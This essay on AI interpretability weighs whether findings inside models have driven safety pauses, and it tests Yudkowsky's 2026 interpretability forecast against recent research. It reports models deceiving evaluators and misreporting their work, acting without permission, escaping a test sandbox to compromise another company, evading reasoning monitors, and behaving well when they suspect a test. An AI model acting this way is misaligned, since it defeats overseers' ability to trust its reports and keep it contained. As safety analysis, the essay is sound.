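In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everybody would stop if an alarm detected deceptive thoughts in an AI. Developers have delayed, paused or cancelled several models since the start of 2025, but there seems to be no public case where an interpretability finding was the reason.

The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. OpenAI scrapped the release in late September, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking for permission. These were tests of behavior, and CNA does not mention anyone examining the model's internals.

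Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model for future versions of GPT-6, and train it further with rewards for correct behavior. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months after the cancellation.

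The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. The model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled GPT-6.1. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Because the report compares the model with GPT-6, it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's deception OpenAI removed. Yudkowsky and Soares feared that thoughtless engineers would retrain an AI until the warning signs disappeared. OpenAI did retrain, but it released the model with some warning signs still present and said so publicly.

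OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some AI training in the summer of 2026 after real break-ins. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

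Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly and that its internals showed it was aware of doing so. The company released the model that month and paused training only after the incidents. The Redwood Research author had already written that evidence from internals alone was unlikely to lead to drastic action.

Both companies used part of the time to contain their models better. OpenAI cut off internet access for models in training, and Nolan describes new monitoring at both companies that can automatically halt a suspicious task. OpenAI had already equipped GPT-5.6 with detectors that read its activations, but those screen for users who want help with cyberattacks. Measures like these can prevent harm even if nobody knows how to change the tendency behind it.

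OpenAI also trained its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to respect restrictions. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives 48 percent and zero for a test of this kind.) The repair looks successful, and it began with a fault that people discovered from the outside. However, Zvi notes that GPT-6 Astra often suspected it was being tested, sometimes without saying so, and it may have behaved better for that reason. In the model's system card, OpenAI stresses the need for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their written reasoning.

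Other delays had even less to do with the models' internals. In February 2025, Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week because its staff feared the model could help people make biological weapons. After more testing, they decided it was less capable than they had thought, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Two months later, some of OpenAI's expert testers had misgivings about an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but the company released it anyway and withdrew it three days later, as FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that in February 2026 Anthropic had rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities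 outgrew its ability to control them.

Anthropic at least gave its interpretability researchers a say before its staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent. The company set aside 24 hours for alignment tests and a review by a team that included these researchers, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card. The model went into use after the review, and the same summary says Anthropic found no coherent harmful goals in it. As far as the public knows, no interpretability tool has caught a model planning to kill people, so nobody has had to decide what to do about such a finding.

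Companies have not stopped completely over any of the warning signs they did notice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the steps OpenAI and Anthropic had taken by August to slow down and comments, "But neither is stopping." On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also called six weeks a substantial delay, because he says American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models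 seldom exceeds a year. If so, a company that stopped on its own because of something it saw inside a model would delay the field by a year at most, which is less than the two years Yudkowsky allowed in item 26.

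## Yudkowsky's forecast of what would be understood by the end of 2026

One of lc's complaints about *AGI Ruin* was that Yudkowsky never said in it what level of understanding he expected researchers not to reach. He had named one, at least for a fixed date, on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, he asks whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a large language model that AI researchers and cognitive scientists would not have recognized in 2006. He chose 2006, a little arbitrarily, as a date before the rise of deep learning, the use of many-layered networks that led to today's models.

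A LessWrong commenter dates the market to 2022. It cannot be older than that February, when researchers published the experiment that prompted it.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) looked for where a language model stores a fact. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of a sentence's subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored its normal activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in some of the middle layers mattered most.

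*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also describes how the researchers edited facts in a model. By changing a small set of weights in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, they taught it that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They stress on the paper's website that the model did more than repeat the new sentence, because it applied the false fact in very different contexts. Yudkowsky gives the example that the model, if asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, would direct the traveler to Rome.

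The method changes one fact at a time, in only one direction. Changing both "the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" takes two edits. Other researchers later found that the first step, the search for the right layers, hardly predicted where an edit would succeed. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the edited weights had stored the fact.

Yudkowsky had a different reservation. He thought the pioneers of "Good Old-Fashioned AI", who wrote a program's knowledge by hand as explicit symbols, could have recorded the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). He wanted to know how GPT-J gets from that fact to a set of travel directions, which the experiment did not show.

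### The rules and the price

Yudkowsky decides the outcome by his own judgment. He ruled out stored facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and spatial coordinates, which video games used long before 2006. He knew of nobody who had found such coordinates inside a language model and said that finding them would be a mighty triumph, but it still would not count. He also ruled out any statistical or biologically inspired method that people had in 2006, even if a language model had taught itself the method. One of his examples is k-nearest-neighbor, which classifies something by looking up the most similar cases on record.

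Yudkowsky said that earlier AI methods could not invent funny new jokes or carry on a realistic conversation. He expected that by the end of 2026 people would not have "any inkling of the cognition" that lets language models do so much more. He thought they would be able to track down only the more trivial steps. This forecast extends the claim in item 25 of his 2022 list, that we have no idea what goes on inside a network, by more than four years.

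A trader who was studying small chess-playing models asked Yudkowsky for the simplest ability that would settle the market as YES if researchers fully understood it. Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." The trader had hoped for something narrower to work on, and doubted that chess would qualify, because people already knew how to write chess programs.

The price of a YES share is roughly the probability that traders assign to that outcome. One trader bought at 46 percent. The price was 26 percent when 789 people had traded on Yudkowsky's question, and 11 percent when 802 had, probably later in 2025. That last price cannot reflect anything researchers found in 2026. The price also depends on how traders expect Yudkowsky to rule, so it may be low partly because they expect him to be strict. He once held NO shares but sold them to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest,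 according to a comment that only the market's judge could have written. The market runs to the end of 2026, and he does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Sums and rhymes

Anthropic's researchers published two of the best-known candidates in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, such as 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit exactly. The model combines the two to get 95. Yet when asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school.

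Nobody designed this procedure, and few people would have guessed it, but both parts of it are old. People have always estimated, and working out a last digit needs only a small table. Addition is also one of the least impressive things a computer can do, so Yudkowsky would almost certainly reject this candidate.

The other finding is that Claude plans rhymes in advance. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Claude was already considering rhymes at the line break, and it wrote the second line to arrive at "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025). When they suppressed "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote a line that ended in "habit", so the early activity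 for "rabbit" had helped to produce the original line.

This candidate is harder to dismiss. Choosing a goal and working toward it is planning, which AI programs did decades before 2006. Those programs could not write a passable couplet on any subject, an ability much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he mentioned jokes and conversation. The researchers explained one step of this new ability, and that step was a familiar kind of planning.

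### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. As Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, the researchers take a word such as "France", calculate which change in a layer's activations would most increase the model's tendency to say it later, and average the result over about a thousand prompts. The directions they get for many words make up the workspace.

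In one test, researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. "France" became active in the workspace, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "China", Claude answered that the currency was the yuan. When they disrupted the whole workspace, Claude could still do easy tasks but not hard ones. However, the workspace typically holds only 6 or 7 percent of what the model represents about a concept, by one statistical measure.

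The disruption experiment supports this candidate because it links the workspace to the kind of reasoning that sets recent models apart. But Yudkowsky could say, based on the name, that Anthropic found another old idea in a new place. Psychologists proposed in the 1980s that the human mind has a global workspace, and AI programmers had been building systems around a shared "blackboard" since the 1970s.

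### Readable neurons

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the view, which he had helped to establish, that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it detects a V shape found in both. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts their positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what one treats as a single job.

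According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the same researcher could interpret 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from better tools, a more generous standard or both. Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

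Two papers in November gave firmer evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe them in plain English. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (word fragments). Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

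Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In this work for Anthropic, they found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread out.

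These results count against item 33 of Yudkowsky's list, where he guessed that very little inside GPT-3 would translate well into human thought. But they do little to settle his market as YES, because a discovery counts only if nobody in 2006 would have recognized it and people can understand it now. The more ordinary the contents of a network turn out to be, the fewer such discoveries there are to make. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the righteous feeling people get when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. No program of 2006 had a symbol for that feeling, but any psychologist would have recognized it.

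Cammarata's account of how neurons develop is a better candidate than any single neuron. He describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He thinks neurons generally branch out in this way. But by the 1980s linguists had already described word meanings that spread in similar chains, and Cammarata's account is more about how a network acquires concepts than how it uses them to hold a conversation.

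Yudkowsky responded to the essay with a parable, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) interpreted as sharp skepticism. Zvi thought he had become slightly less pessimistic, "but not all that much". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. That is lower than Yudkowsky and Soares's lowest guess of 1/5,000 (0.02 percent), though theirs was about progress toward solving the big problems.

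### Where the threshold lies

Traders were arguing about what should count long before these findings appeared. One cited research showing that language models keep track of which person goes with which city by attaching matching labels, which are lists of numbers, to both. Another replied that the old symbolic programs also recorded such pairings, with expressions like lives(Alice,Paris). The labels were a new way to represent a familiar kind of information, and Yudkowsky's rules are mainly about the information represented. Someone also cited a simplified network that had developed an optimization method its discoverers called novel. This may be the clearest example of a new algorithm, but the network was not a language model, and the method does not explain how any system talks.

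Another trader asked what would happen if everything inside a language model consisted of a dozen or so familiar components. Then only their arrangement could be new, and even that might follow familiar principles. This is a serious difficulty because nearly any mechanism looks familiar once it is broken into small enough steps. A judge who looks at the steps will therefore always rule NO, though one who looks at the whole mechanism may rule YES quite early.

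Yudkowsky could reasonably reject every finding described here under a literal reading of the rules. His prediction that people would not have "any inkling" looks weaker, because the experiments on verse and on the workspace give an inkling of how a model composes a line or reasons through a step it doesn't write out. Nobody can yet explain why a model talks like a person, however.

### What a ruling would show

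The forecast is evidence that Yudkowsky expected interpretability to move slowly. If he rules YES, he will have underestimated its progress. Interpretability could still be moving too slowly, since his complaint was about its speed relative to AI, which has also advanced very quickly. Developers also could not tell from one unfamiliar mechanism, perhaps for making jokes, whether a model was planning to kill people or how to build one that was not. Nanda gives a reason for caution even about neurons that people can read. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

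A ruling of NO would be equally weak evidence about whether the research is worth doing. Developers who look for danger inside a model mostly look for things people have understood for thousands of years, such as lying, guilt and the suspicion of being watched. The features and probes that exposed harmful tendencies in the models of 2025 and 2026 detected concepts of this kind. Even a perfect lie detector would not count under Yudkowsky's rules, because lying was already familiar in 2006.
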